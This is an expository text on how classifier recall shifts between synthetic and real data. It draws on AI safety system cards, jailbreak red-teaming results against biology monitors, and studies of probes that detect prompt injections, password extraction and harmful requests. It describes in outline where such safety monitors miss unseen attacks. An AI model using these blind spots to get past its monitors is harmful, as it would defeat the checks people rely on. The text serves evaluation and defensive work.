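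Real classifiers show this kind of shift too. For one value in Yeste and Rosso's study, concern for equality and justice for all people, the classifier found 55% of the positive sentences in manifestos but only 41% of those in news. It also wrongly flagged 8.1% of the negative sentences in manifestos and 2.8% of those in news. Positive and negative sentences both tended to score higher in manifestos, so the same threshold gave a higher recall there than in news.

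### Recall figures in system cards

AI companies sometimes report recall in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives two figures for a system meant to stop a model from helping people make biological weapons. The model, ChatGPT agent, can browse the web and run code. A fast classifier first checks whether text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model, called the monitor, checks whether the text is safe to show.

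OpenAI set the first classifier's threshold to reach a recall of at least 0.95, and reports a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. It does not say in the card whether it set the threshold and measured recall on separate data, or how many positive examples it had. If it used the same data for both, the 0.960 mostly reflects the target. It could still be close to the true recall on similar text, because setting a threshold inflates recall very little when there are thousands of positives.

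The text was meant to represent production traffic, which is what real users send and receive. This should help keep the source gap small, but the synthetic labels are another source of doubt. Another model presumably assigned them, so the reported recall is the share of text labelled as biology by that model that the classifier also flagged. If the labelling model missed a tenth of the real biology text, and the classifier caught only half of that tenth, true recall would be 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.91.

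The monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on hard cases that OpenAI deliberately collected and biology experts labelled by hand. These included borderline cases and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Recall is probably higher on ordinary dangerous requests, but it could be lower on new jailbreaks, particularly if OpenAI used the missed examples to improve the monitor.

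The first classifier's recall of 0.960 is for all biology text, most of which may be harmless. Its recall on the dangerous part could be higher or lower, so the product of the two figures, 0.80, is not the recall of the whole system, even though text reaches the monitor only if the first classifier flags it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, repeats both figures. OpenAI used the same classifier and monitor without retesting them. Both systems check the model's answers as well as what users write, and those answers now came from a new model. The old figures do not show whether recall stayed the same on them.

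The card does contain newer evidence about the monitor. People on a red-teaming platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get dangerous biological information from GPT-5's reasoning model, and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks. OpenAI sorted these into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged that the other two had been wrongly counted as successes. Without those two, the monitor caught all 58, which would put recall above 0.93 with 95% confidence if the examples were independent, but they came from only six types of jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to non-public details of the safeguards, found one jailbreak that got past every layer.

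OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) describes a similar two-stage system for cybersecurity but does not give its recall. It does report how often the model itself responded safely, with separate results for anonymised production data and synthetic data. GPT-5.4 Thinking responded safely to 97.8% of the production examples and 98.7% of the synthetic ones. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 86.6% and 93.0%. Both sets were deliberately difficult and may have covered different requests, so the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of source. However, anyone who saw only the synthetic results would have thought GPT-5.1 considerably safer than it was on the production examples.

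OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes biology tests that used held-out synthetic prompts, red-teaming prompts and production prompts. It reports safe responses to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, but does not break these results down by source. Its tests of known types of jailbreak come closer to checking whether results depend on the source, because half the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

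## What a classifier learns from a single source

A classifier trained on fraud requests generated by one language model can learn what distinguishes fraud from harmless messages, but it can also learn that model's writing style. Both help it separate positives from negatives in its training set. The style doesn't help it recognize real fraud requests, so a classifier that relies on style has lower recall on them.

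### Cues that go with the label

Texts from one source tend to share wording, length, format and topics, and a classifier can use any of these as a cue. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that identified which of five 2024 chat models wrote a text with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words. It was 73.1% when they kept only formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and replaced everything else with a placeholder. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on".

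Content also reveals the source. Accuracy was 58.1% after another language model summarised each answer in one paragraph. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used only the mix of settings in each part of a story to identify its author, human or model. In English, this method recognised 97% of the human-written texts and 56% of those by the hardest model to identify.

A cue distorts recall only if it is correlated with the label. Suppose the company takes its harmless messages from its own logs, while a language model writes all the fraud requests. Any sign that the model wrote a message is then also a sign of fraud. A classifier that only recognised the model's prose would have a recall of 1 and no false positives on this data, but it would miss every fraud request that a person wrote. If the model also writes the harmless messages, most of these cues no longer separate the two classes.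 Some may still do so, because the model may use certain phrases only when it is asked to write fraud requests.

### A stock phrase

Suppose 80% of the generated fraud requests contain the phrase "I need this done discreetly", which also appears in 1 of the 1,000 harmless messages but never in real fraud requests. Another 9 harmless messages contain a word that is real evidence of fraud, such as "phishing", as do 74% of fraud requests, whether generated or real. In the generated requests, the phrase and the fraud words occur independently.

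A classifier that flags any message with the phrase or a fraud word misses only the generated requests that have neither, a share of 0.20 × 0.26 = 0.052. Its recall on generated text is therefore about 0.95, with a false positive rate of 0.01. The phrase never appears in real requests, so recall on them is 0.74. These are the figures from the original fraud example, so a single stock phrase can produce the whole 21-point source gap. A random split can't reveal this, because the phrase is about equally common in the training, validation and test sets.

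The loss can be much larger at a stricter threshold. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, scores a message by multiplying one ratio per cue. For a cue that is present, the ratio is the share of training positives that contain it divided by the share of training negatives that do. For an absent cue, the ratio uses the shares that lack it. The phrase multiplies the score by 0.80/0.001 = 800 when present and by 0.20/0.999, or about 0.2, when absent. A fraud word multiplies the score by 0.74/0.009, or about 82, when present and by 0.26/0.991, or about 0.26, when absent.

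| Phrase | Fraud word | Score | Share of generated fraud | Share of real fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 66,000 | 59% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 210 | 21% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 16 | 15% | 74% |
| No | No | 0.05 | 5% | 26% |

With a threshold of 10, this classifier flags the same messages as before. With a threshold of 100, it catches no real fraud, even though catching 80% of generated fraud with a false positive rate of only 0.001 makes the threshold look sensible and cautious. A message with the phrase and no fraud word outscores one with a fraud word and no phrase, and every real request loses four-fifths of its score because it lacks the phrase.

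In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to judge film reviews, sort news by topic and detect spam. They trained some on real text only and others on text partly or entirely generated by language models. The classifiers trained on generated text tended to be more confident about generated text. Wu and colleagues could tell from a classifier's scores on 200 generated texts whether it had been trained on any, with an average accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who uses such inflated scores to set a threshold will set it too high for real text.

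A trace does not have to lower accuracy much, though. Wu and colleagues made sure the classifiers trained on generated text did about as well on real test data as the others. For news and spam, they had the language models paraphrase real examples, which probably kept the generated text closer to real text than writing from scratch would have.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Leave-one-source-out testing, one way to look for source gaps, means training on all sources but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied it to detectors of malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such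 as an email. Fomin merged two datasets of password attacks, leaving 17 sources to hold out.

The main detector was a probe that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset supplied both training and test examples, and 0.912 in leave-one-source-out testing. Probes on three other models had cross-validation AUCs of at least 0.998, but their leave-one-source-out AUCs were 0.920 (Gemma-3-27B), 0.845 (Qwen-3.5-4B) and 0.829 (Qwen-3.5-2B). Fomin puts the gap at 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models.

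Part of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin combined the results. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the overall AUC compares scores from all these probes as if they shared one scale. Accuracy, measured on each dataset separately, avoids this problem, and it also fell. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare probes that had seen the dataset in training with probes that had not.

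| Dataset | Accuracy, same-source test | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. But the same-source results did not indicate that accuracy would fall by 20 points on mosscap and by only 1 on safeguard. Deepset had the worst same-source result, yet it was one of the two datasets where accuracy fell least.

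The mosscap prompts are all attempts to extract a password. Fomin put the same system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) in front of every one, telling the model to guard the word "LIGHTHOUSE". That system prompt is an obvious cue, and a probe trained on some of these prompts could recognise the rest by it alone.

Accuracy on a dataset of only malicious prompts is the same as recall. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe's recall on the six such datasets, each left out in turn, was:

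| Dataset | Type of attack | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| mosscap | Password extraction | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
| yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but recall on the two differed by 48 points. Results also depended heavily on the model. The probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, although its cross-validation AUC was as good as the Llama probe's.

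A left-out dataset can be hard for reasons unrelated to cues. Without mosscap, for instance, the probe has no comparable set of password attacks to learn from. To see how much the type of attack mattered, Fomin also left out whole categories at a time. Overall accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than when leaving out single datasets, so most of the loss occurred even with other examples of the same category in the training data. But accuracy on harmful requests fell much more, from 71.1% to 44.6%, when AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out, which suggests that each had helped the probe with the other.

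The gap averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a substantial share of both malicious and harmless prompts. It therefore does not depend on the 11 of 17 datasets that contain only one kind of prompt, where recognising the dataset is enough to know the label.

### Evidence on the cause

Fomin showed that a prompt's source can usually be identified from the activations. A classifier trained to name the dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many parts that are easier to interpret. With the raw activations that the main probe used, accuracy was 89.1%. The probe could therefore have used the source as a cue, but these results don't show whether it did.

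If source cues caused the gap, removing them should narrow it. Fomin tried seven repairs, which changed overall leave-one-source-out performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points:

- training against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset (+0.4)
- removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset (−1.75)
- two ways of giving prompts from small datasets more weight (−1.0 and −0.5)
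- balancing the categories of attack (−0.8)
- balancing malicious and harmless prompts (about 0)
- deleting 22 suspect features from a probe on Gemma-3-27B (+0.7)

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Fomin concludes that the information that identifies a dataset partly overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, so deleting one damages the other. That would explain why the repairs failed, although Fomin did not try every possible setting for them.

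Fomin also looked for individual features that acted as shortcuts, meaning that their weight fell by more than half when some dataset was left out of training. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama probe, 14 were shortcuts. Yet deleting all 14 changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The loss on unseen datasets is well supported, but how much of it comes from source cues is uncertain.

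Not every detector loses recall on a new source. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and recall on the unseen family averaged 99.98%, with no false positives. Attacks with such a narrow goal may have more in common than Fomin's did. However, the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool, so a detector that had learned to recognise that pool would also have done well.

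### What the probes had learned

Changing the text is another way to find out which cues a classifier uses. Wang, Wei and colleagues did this with probes for harmful requests in *False Sense of Security* (2025). When the training and test examples came from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98%. They then trained probes on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful requests, and tested them on three unseen datasets.

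Wang and colleagues describe the resulting drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 points, but the drops were much larger on harmful text than on harmless text. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, where it is again the same as recall, and by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. One probe, trained on activations from Gemma-3-27B and a set called ForbiddenQuestions, scored 99.4% on its own sources but caught none of the HarmBench requests.

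Recall near zero suggests that the probe relied on a cue that indicated the wrong label in the new data. One possible cue is grammar. If most harmful training examples are questions and most harmless ones are instructions, a probe can learn to treat instructions as harmless and then miss harmful requests phrased as instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they ran several experiments on wording.

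The first experiments used naive Bayes classifiers whose only input was counts of words and short phrases. Most were over 95% accurate on same-source tests. A probe can therefore pass such a test by detecting differences in wording rather than harm, although these results don't show that the probes relied on the same words as the classifiers.

Next, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes had flagged at least 98.6% of the original requests, and they still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process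 (stop a running program).

These results are good evidence that phrasing and single words strongly affected the probes. They don't show that the probes ignored meaning altogether, since replacing the harmful content stopped them from flagging some requests. The paraphrases are also in GPT-4o's style, which may explain part of the improvement.

When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the language models whether requests were harmful, the models were right about at least 96.5% of those in AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could therefore recognise the unseen requests as harmful, but the probes had not learned to detect this from the models' activations.

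Training on more sources may help. For Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes, each trained on two datasets, caught 15% to 42% of AdvBench and 8% to 29% of HarmBench. Fomin's, trained on 16 datasets, caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. The number of sources may explain only part of the difference, because the studies differ in other ways too, and when Fomin left one of these two datasets out of training, the other was still included.

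### When one model supplies the labels

A classifier can also learn patterns in how a particular person or model labelled its training data. Developers often have a language model label a large body of text, train a classifier on most of it, and test the classifier on the rest. Measured recall is then the share of the labelling model's positives that the classifier flags. This is still true when the test text comes from a new source, if the same model labels it.

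In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove unsafe text from the web pages used to train a language model. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and held out some of these scores as the ground truth. The filter combined a classifier trained on such scores with a language model that followed the same scoring instructions. It caught 95.4% of the pages GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, while Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, caught 10.4%.

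Under the scoring instructions, a page could get a 1 for mild profanity such as "damn" or a passing reference to alcohol, so the result does not mean Llama Guard would miss nine-tenths of dangerous text. When only scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe, Llama Guard's recall rose to 26.5% and the combined filter's fell to 74.8%. The comparison shows which filter better reproduces GPT-4o-mini's scores, which is useful to anyone who wants a cheaper substitute for GPT-4o-mini. Somebody would have to check the scores independently to learn what share of truly harmful pages each filter catches.

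When the same model labels both the training and test data, the test also hides the labelling errors that the classifier copies. In the ChatGPT agent example, the labelling model missed a tenth of the biology text, so true recall was about 0.91 instead of the reported 0.96. If the classifier had also trained on that model's labels, it would have learned to treat the missed kinds of text as negatives, and might have caught only 5% of that text instead of half. True recall would then be 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.87, but reported recall would still be 0.96.

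Asking people to check the model's labels may not be enough. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the majority vote of annotators who worked unaided, and 0.79 against that of other annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions first. Some of the increase may be genuine, if the suggestions pointed out themes that people would otherwise have missed. But a developer who saw only the second figure couldn't tell how far GPT-4's labels differed from those of people working on their own.

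Using a different model for the test labels only partly solves the problem, because models can share errors. In the same experiment, labels from Llama 3.1 70B had an average F1 of 0.44 against unaided annotators' labels and 0.62 against GPT-4's. The task was subjective and the annotators often disagreed, so the gap may be smaller where the categories are clearer.

Human labels are not always a better standard than a model's. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of web text, six people sorted documents by features such as subject and education level. On average, each person agreed more with two language models than with the other people. This suggests that on some tasks a model's labels are at least as close to the general view as one person's. A classifier trained on a model's labels would still copy their errors, and a test labeled by the same model would not count them as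 errors.

*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used a model's labels for training but not for its main test. It trained probes to predict whether a language model's reasoning would reach the right answer to a mathematics problem. For the first model studied, GPT-4o mini labelled the training and validation sets, and paid annotators labelled the test set. Even with a reference answer to check against, the annotators agreed with GPT-4o mini on only 90.9% to 94.8% of test examples, depending on the dataset. For a second model, GPT-4o mini labelled all three sets, and the paper advises caution about those results. A classifier with a recall of 0.95 misses only 5 positives in 100, so label errors at a rate of 5% to 9%, similar to this disagreement, could easily change its measured recall.

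## Why the best classifier on one source may be the wrong choice elsewhere

Some classifiers rely on a source's cues more than others, so they lose different amounts of recall on a new source. Validation on generated text can therefore favour the wrong classifier. If every classifier lost the same amount, the company would still deploy the right one, although the recall it reported would be wrong.

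### A reversed ranking

Suppose again that 80% of generated fraud requests contain a stock phrase that real ones never contain. The company compares three classifiers, each with a false positive rate of 0.01:

- A flags any message with the phrase or a word from a short list of fraud words. These words appear in 74% of fraud requests, generated or real.
- B has a longer list, which covers 80% of fraud requests. It also flags the phrase, but only in messages that mention money, as half of fraud requests do.
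- C ignores the phrase and has the longest list, which covers 85%.

If all these features occur independently, the true recalls are:

| Classifier | Recall on generated text | Recall on traffic | Source gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

Ranked by recall, the candidates come in the reverse order on traffic from their order on generated text. The loss from a wrong choice is the best candidate's recall on traffic minus the chosen candidate's. Here it is 0.85 − 0.74 = 0.11, so by choosing A the company misses 26 of every 100 real fraud requests instead of 15.

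For any two classifiers, with S and T as before and G for the source gap,

T_A − T_C = (S_A − S_C) − (G_A − G_C).

Classifier A's recall is 10 points higher than C's on generated text, but its source gap is 21 points larger, so its recall on traffic is 11 points lower. The classifier that leads on the original source stays ahead on a new one only if any extra drop in its recall is smaller than its original lead.

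This problem is separate from the inflation of the winner's score, and a larger validation set makes it worse. C might win by luck with 10 generated positives, but A would almost always win with 1,000.

Classifiers have to be compared at equal false positive rates, because a bad choice can also cause false alarms. *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) reports that fake-image detectors chosen by validation accuracy caught 99.0% of fakes in validation and 98.7% on held-out test images. But their specificity, the share of real images correctly identified as real, fell from 97.8% to 78.9%, and they made 2.1 times as many errors as an alternative built by averaging the model's weights.

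### Anthropic's filter for training text

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at the AI company Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a language model's training text. They needed a classifier to find harmful documents but had no labelled examples to test it on, so they generated some. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, which does not refuse harmful requests, wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

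Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with written rules, was the best classifier on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second with 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all the training text would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier for the full scan and tried adding the prompted one as a second step.

They then trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and tested them on WMDP. Filtering with the small classifier alone, at one threshold, lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. When the prompted classifier was the second step, filtering slightly raised WMDP accuracy.

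Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm may be hard to specify in a simple prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labelled examples. The two explanations are compatible, since a rule that works on clear-cut generated answers may fail on a real document that is harder to judge.

The study reports F1 rather than recall, so it does not show that the classifier with the higher recall on synthetic documents had the lower recall on real ones. The prompted classifier's F1 of 0.96 is possible with any recall from 0.92 to 1, and the small classifier's F1 of 0.94 with any recall from 0.89 to 1, so the small classifier may have had the higher recall even on the synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues also did not filter with the prompted classifier alone. If it only re-checked documents that the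 small classifier had flagged, it could remove false alarms but not find documents the small classifier had missed. Even so, a second step with a recall of at least 0.92 should have kept most of the correct flags, so its failure suggests that it did worse on real documents than on synthetic ones.

The prompted classifier may also have had an advantage because the same model wrote the test. *Silencer* (2025) found that language models generally did better on tests they had generated themselves, with an average bias of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) investigates the same kind of bias. But taking a test that a model wrote itself is somewhat different from classifying documents it wrote, and Chen and colleagues did not isolate the effect. They could have done so by having another company's model answer the same questions and then comparing the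 classifiers again. The lead was only 0.02, so even a small advantage could have decided the ranking.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the intended kind of harmful information. Such a review checks precision but can't show which harmful documents a classifier missed. They avoided choosing the wrong classifier because they also measured how each filter affected a trained model, and they used the small classifier alone.

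### A ranking that reversed over time

A ranking of classifiers can also change when people wrote all the text. In *RecallRisk-BERT*, Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026) classified 54,165 US records of medical device recalls, here meaning withdrawals or corrections of faulty products. One task was to predict how dangerous each fault was, from Class I (most serious) to Class III.

They compared three models. LightGBM combines many decision trees. PubMedBERT is a language model trained on biomedical text, which they fine-tuned for this task. RecallRisk-BERT is their extension of PubMedBERT that also predicts the cause of the fault. They tested all three on a random fifth of the records. In a second test, they trained the models only on records from before May 2021 and tested them on later ones, starting with that month. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

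| Model | Random split | Later records |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.856 | 0.358 |
| RecallRisk-BERT | 0.852 | 0.458 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.806 | 0.494 |

The classifiers' ranking on later records was the reverse of their ranking on the random split. Choosing LightGBM based on the random split would have lowered macro-F1 on later records by 0.136. LightGBM's score on those records was also poor in absolute terms. For comparison, always predicting Class II would score 0.311 on data with the same class mix as the whole data set, which is 87.5% Class II.

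LightGBM also went from first to last at predicting the cause of the fault, falling from 0.798 to 0.184. Atalay and Yigit-Sert mention two possible reasons for the general decline. A random split may put records from the same product recall in both the training and test sets, and the kinds of records may have changed over time. They suggest that LightGBM relied more on recurring product codes and specific wording, but they did not separate these causes.

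The choice of measure mattered too. On the random split, recall averaged over the three classes was 0.794 for LightGBM and 0.872 for PubMedBERT. Anyone choosing by recall would have picked PubMedBERT, which had the best macro-F1 on the later records. The paper does not report recall on those records, so it shows a reversal only in macro-F1.

### When rankings carry over

Many rankings of classifiers stay the same when the source changes. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reviews several studies in which models that were more accurate on the original source were usually more accurate on new ones. One proposed explanation is that most of these benchmarks involve only mild changes.

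Teney and colleagues then found exceptions. Using medical images from several hospitals, they retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, for between one and ten passes through the training data. In nearly all the networks, the versions that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be less accurate on new ones. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together, using only the versions trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies had missed it. They also found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets.

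This is a problem for developers choosing between checkpoints of one model, because the general rule comes largely from comparisons of different models and may not hold for versions of the same one.

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measured how well model rankings carried over in biology. They trained 48 networks at a time and calculated "rank transfer", the rank correlation between the networks' validation error and their error on the deployment data. It is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order reverses.

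Rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77 for predicting properties of molecules. It was 0.72 even when the validation molecules came from the same pool as the training ones and the deployment molecules had unfamiliar structures. But on two protein tasks, it was 0.01 and −0.10. In the second, every protein variant in the deployment data worked better than any in the training data, so the networks had to extrapolate. The network with the lowest validation error had a deployment error of 22.92, compared with 20.58 for the best available network. Nagarsekar and colleagues also tried choosing networks by their internal properties instead, but this did not reliably help.

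Choosing a model from a misleading ranking sometimes does little harm. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) compared four programs that detect objects in drone photographs. The best program on real images scored 20.45 out of 100 on them but came last on synthetic images. The program that came first on synthetic images scored 19.13 on real ones, so choosing it would have lowered the real-image score by only 1.32 points. The four real-image scores were so close that their order may have been partly chance. *Synthics* (2026) used synthetic data to choose settings for models of real data. Even picking the tenth-best settings on average reduced performance only slightly, because many settings performed about equally well.

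A small loss does not guarantee good recall either, because every candidate may have poor recall. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on pairs of sources in which positives were about four times as common in one source as in the other, then tested them with this relationship reversed. On a hate speech task, accuracy on the worst combination of source and label averaged only 0.51 with ordinary training. Even if a developer had used the reversed test to choose the best checkpoint, that checkpoint's accuracy on the reversed test would have been well below its accuracy on the original mix.

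### Checking the ranking before deployment

The most direct evidence for choosing a classifier comes from running every candidate on a small sample of real positives. Suppose the company finds 30 real fraud requests. If A and C make independent errors, C will catch more of them than A about 82% of the time, or about 97% of the time with 100 requests. Thirty requests are too few to measure C's recall well, since the standard error is 6.5 points, but they are better for choosing between A and C than 1,000 generated ones. After using them to choose, the company would need other positives to report recall.

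Zhi and colleagues provide a way to check whether a synthetic test agrees with a small real one. For each pair of candidates, they calculate the difference in score on each test and resample the images 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for each difference. They call the preference preserved if both intervals lie on the same side of zero, reversed if they lie on opposite sides, and unresolved if either includes zero.

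One study compared four systems that find debris on roads, using 76 real and 200 synthetic images. Of the six pairs of systems, three kept the same order on both sets, none reversed, and three were unresolved. F1 was 0.08 to 0.21 lower on the synthetic images for all four systems, but the best system was clearly ahead on both sets. So the synthetic test was good enough for choosing the best system, though not for estimating its score or ranking the others.

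Validating classifiers on a new source does not always lead to a better choice than validating on the original one. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for testing models on new sources, reports that validating on a new source worked as well as validating on the original one, or better, but that earlier researchers had found it worked worse on another collection, DomainBed. One possible reason is that the new source also differs from the traffic the classifier will be used on.

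A company with no real positives to spare could test each classifier on text from other language models. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier on text from each of six models and scored it on text from the other five. In 20 of 33 task-language combinations, the classifier with the highest average score was also the best on human-labelled test data. On average, choosing the highest scorer gave an F1 score 0.76 points below that of the best classifier, compared with 2.52 points for always using text from the largest model. The tasks were sorting texts by topic, sentiment or intent, and the prompts included ten examples from human data, which may have made the generated text more realistic. If all the generators used the same stock phrase, this test would not expose a classifier that relied on it.

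If the company suspects a particular cue, it can change it and see which candidates are affected. Deleting the stock phrase from the generated fraud requests would lower A's recall from 0.95 to 0.74 and B's from 0.88 to 0.80, while C's would stay at 0.85. This would give the company the traffic ranking without any real fraud requests, but only because the phrase is the sole difference between generated and real requests in this example. Tan and colleagues recommend a broader stress test, which varies how strongly the source predicts the label and measures how quickly accuracy falls. The company would need positives and negatives from at least two sources to run this test.

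## Detectors of machine-written text on unseen generators

Generated and real fraud requests differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference lowers recall. Detectors of machine-written text allow a cleaner test because their positives are written by language models, so researchers can change the generator while keeping the task the same. Such tests are now common. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), for example, tests trained detectors on text from five open models that supplied none of the training data.

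The generator is only one part of a source. The subject area can also change, for example from news to essays. The way the text is produced can change too, through different prompt instructions, different sampling settings, or a person and a model sharing the work.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Wrongly accusing a student of cheating is usually worse than missing a machine-written essay. Researchers therefore often set a detector's threshold on human texts so that the false positive rate is at most 5%, 1% or even 0.1%, and report recall at that threshold.

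A detector's measured recall on an unseen generator depends on which human texts researchers use to set its threshold. If they use those in the test set, the detector in effect gets a new threshold for every source. The measured recall then leaves out losses from an outdated threshold and includes only those that moving the threshold can't fix. A teacher who buys a finished detector can't adjust it this way without a collection of essays known to be written by people.

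*MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 detectors on text from a single generator. Half of the 2,000 texts were human-written, taken from an existing dataset, and half were generated by one small model, Qwen3-4B. The study used 80% of the texts for training, 10% for validation and the remaining 200 for testing. The best detector, a fine-tuned Longformer (a language model designed for long documents), caught all the machine-written test texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 99% of them at 0.1%.

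Those false positive rates are imprecise because the test set has only about 100 human texts, so 1% means one false alarm and 0.1% means none. Li and colleagues state that they fix thresholds during training or calibration, but not how they chose the thresholds for these two rates. If they chose them using the test texts, the expected false positive rates on new human texts are 2/101 and 1/101, or about 2% and 1%. Longformer's recall is also somewhat inflated because it was the best of 26 detectors on the same 200 texts. The inflation is probably no more than a percentage point or two, since three other detectors caught 98% or 99% of the machine-written texts at the 1% rate.

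A larger limitation is that this was a same-source test, so it does not show whether the detector would recognise another model's text.

### Tests on whole new collections

Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a baseline detector on news articles and social media posts in 22 languages, with machine-written texts from seven models. They tested it on held-out texts from the same two datasets and on two outside collections, SemEval (seven generators) and MIX (a mixture of existing datasets with about 75 generators). For each test set, they used the threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate on that set. They also tried a single threshold of 0.999 on all four test sets, picked by hand to give the best average F1 across them.

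| Test set | Texts | AUC | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 0.999 | False positive rate at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, same source | 51,068 | 0.99 | 98.8% | 96.4% | 1.8% |
| Social media, same source | 138,827 | 0.97 | 88.6% | 83.1% | 3.0% |
| SemEval | 42,378 | 0.83 | 0% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIX | 199,759 | 0.55 | 0% | 48.0% | 40.2% |

Of the six detectors in the study, the baseline had the highest recall on both original datasets and the lowest AUC on both outside ones. Its recall of zero means it could not flag anything without also flagging more than 5% of the human texts, presumably because too many human texts tied for the highest score. Two other detectors had the same problem.

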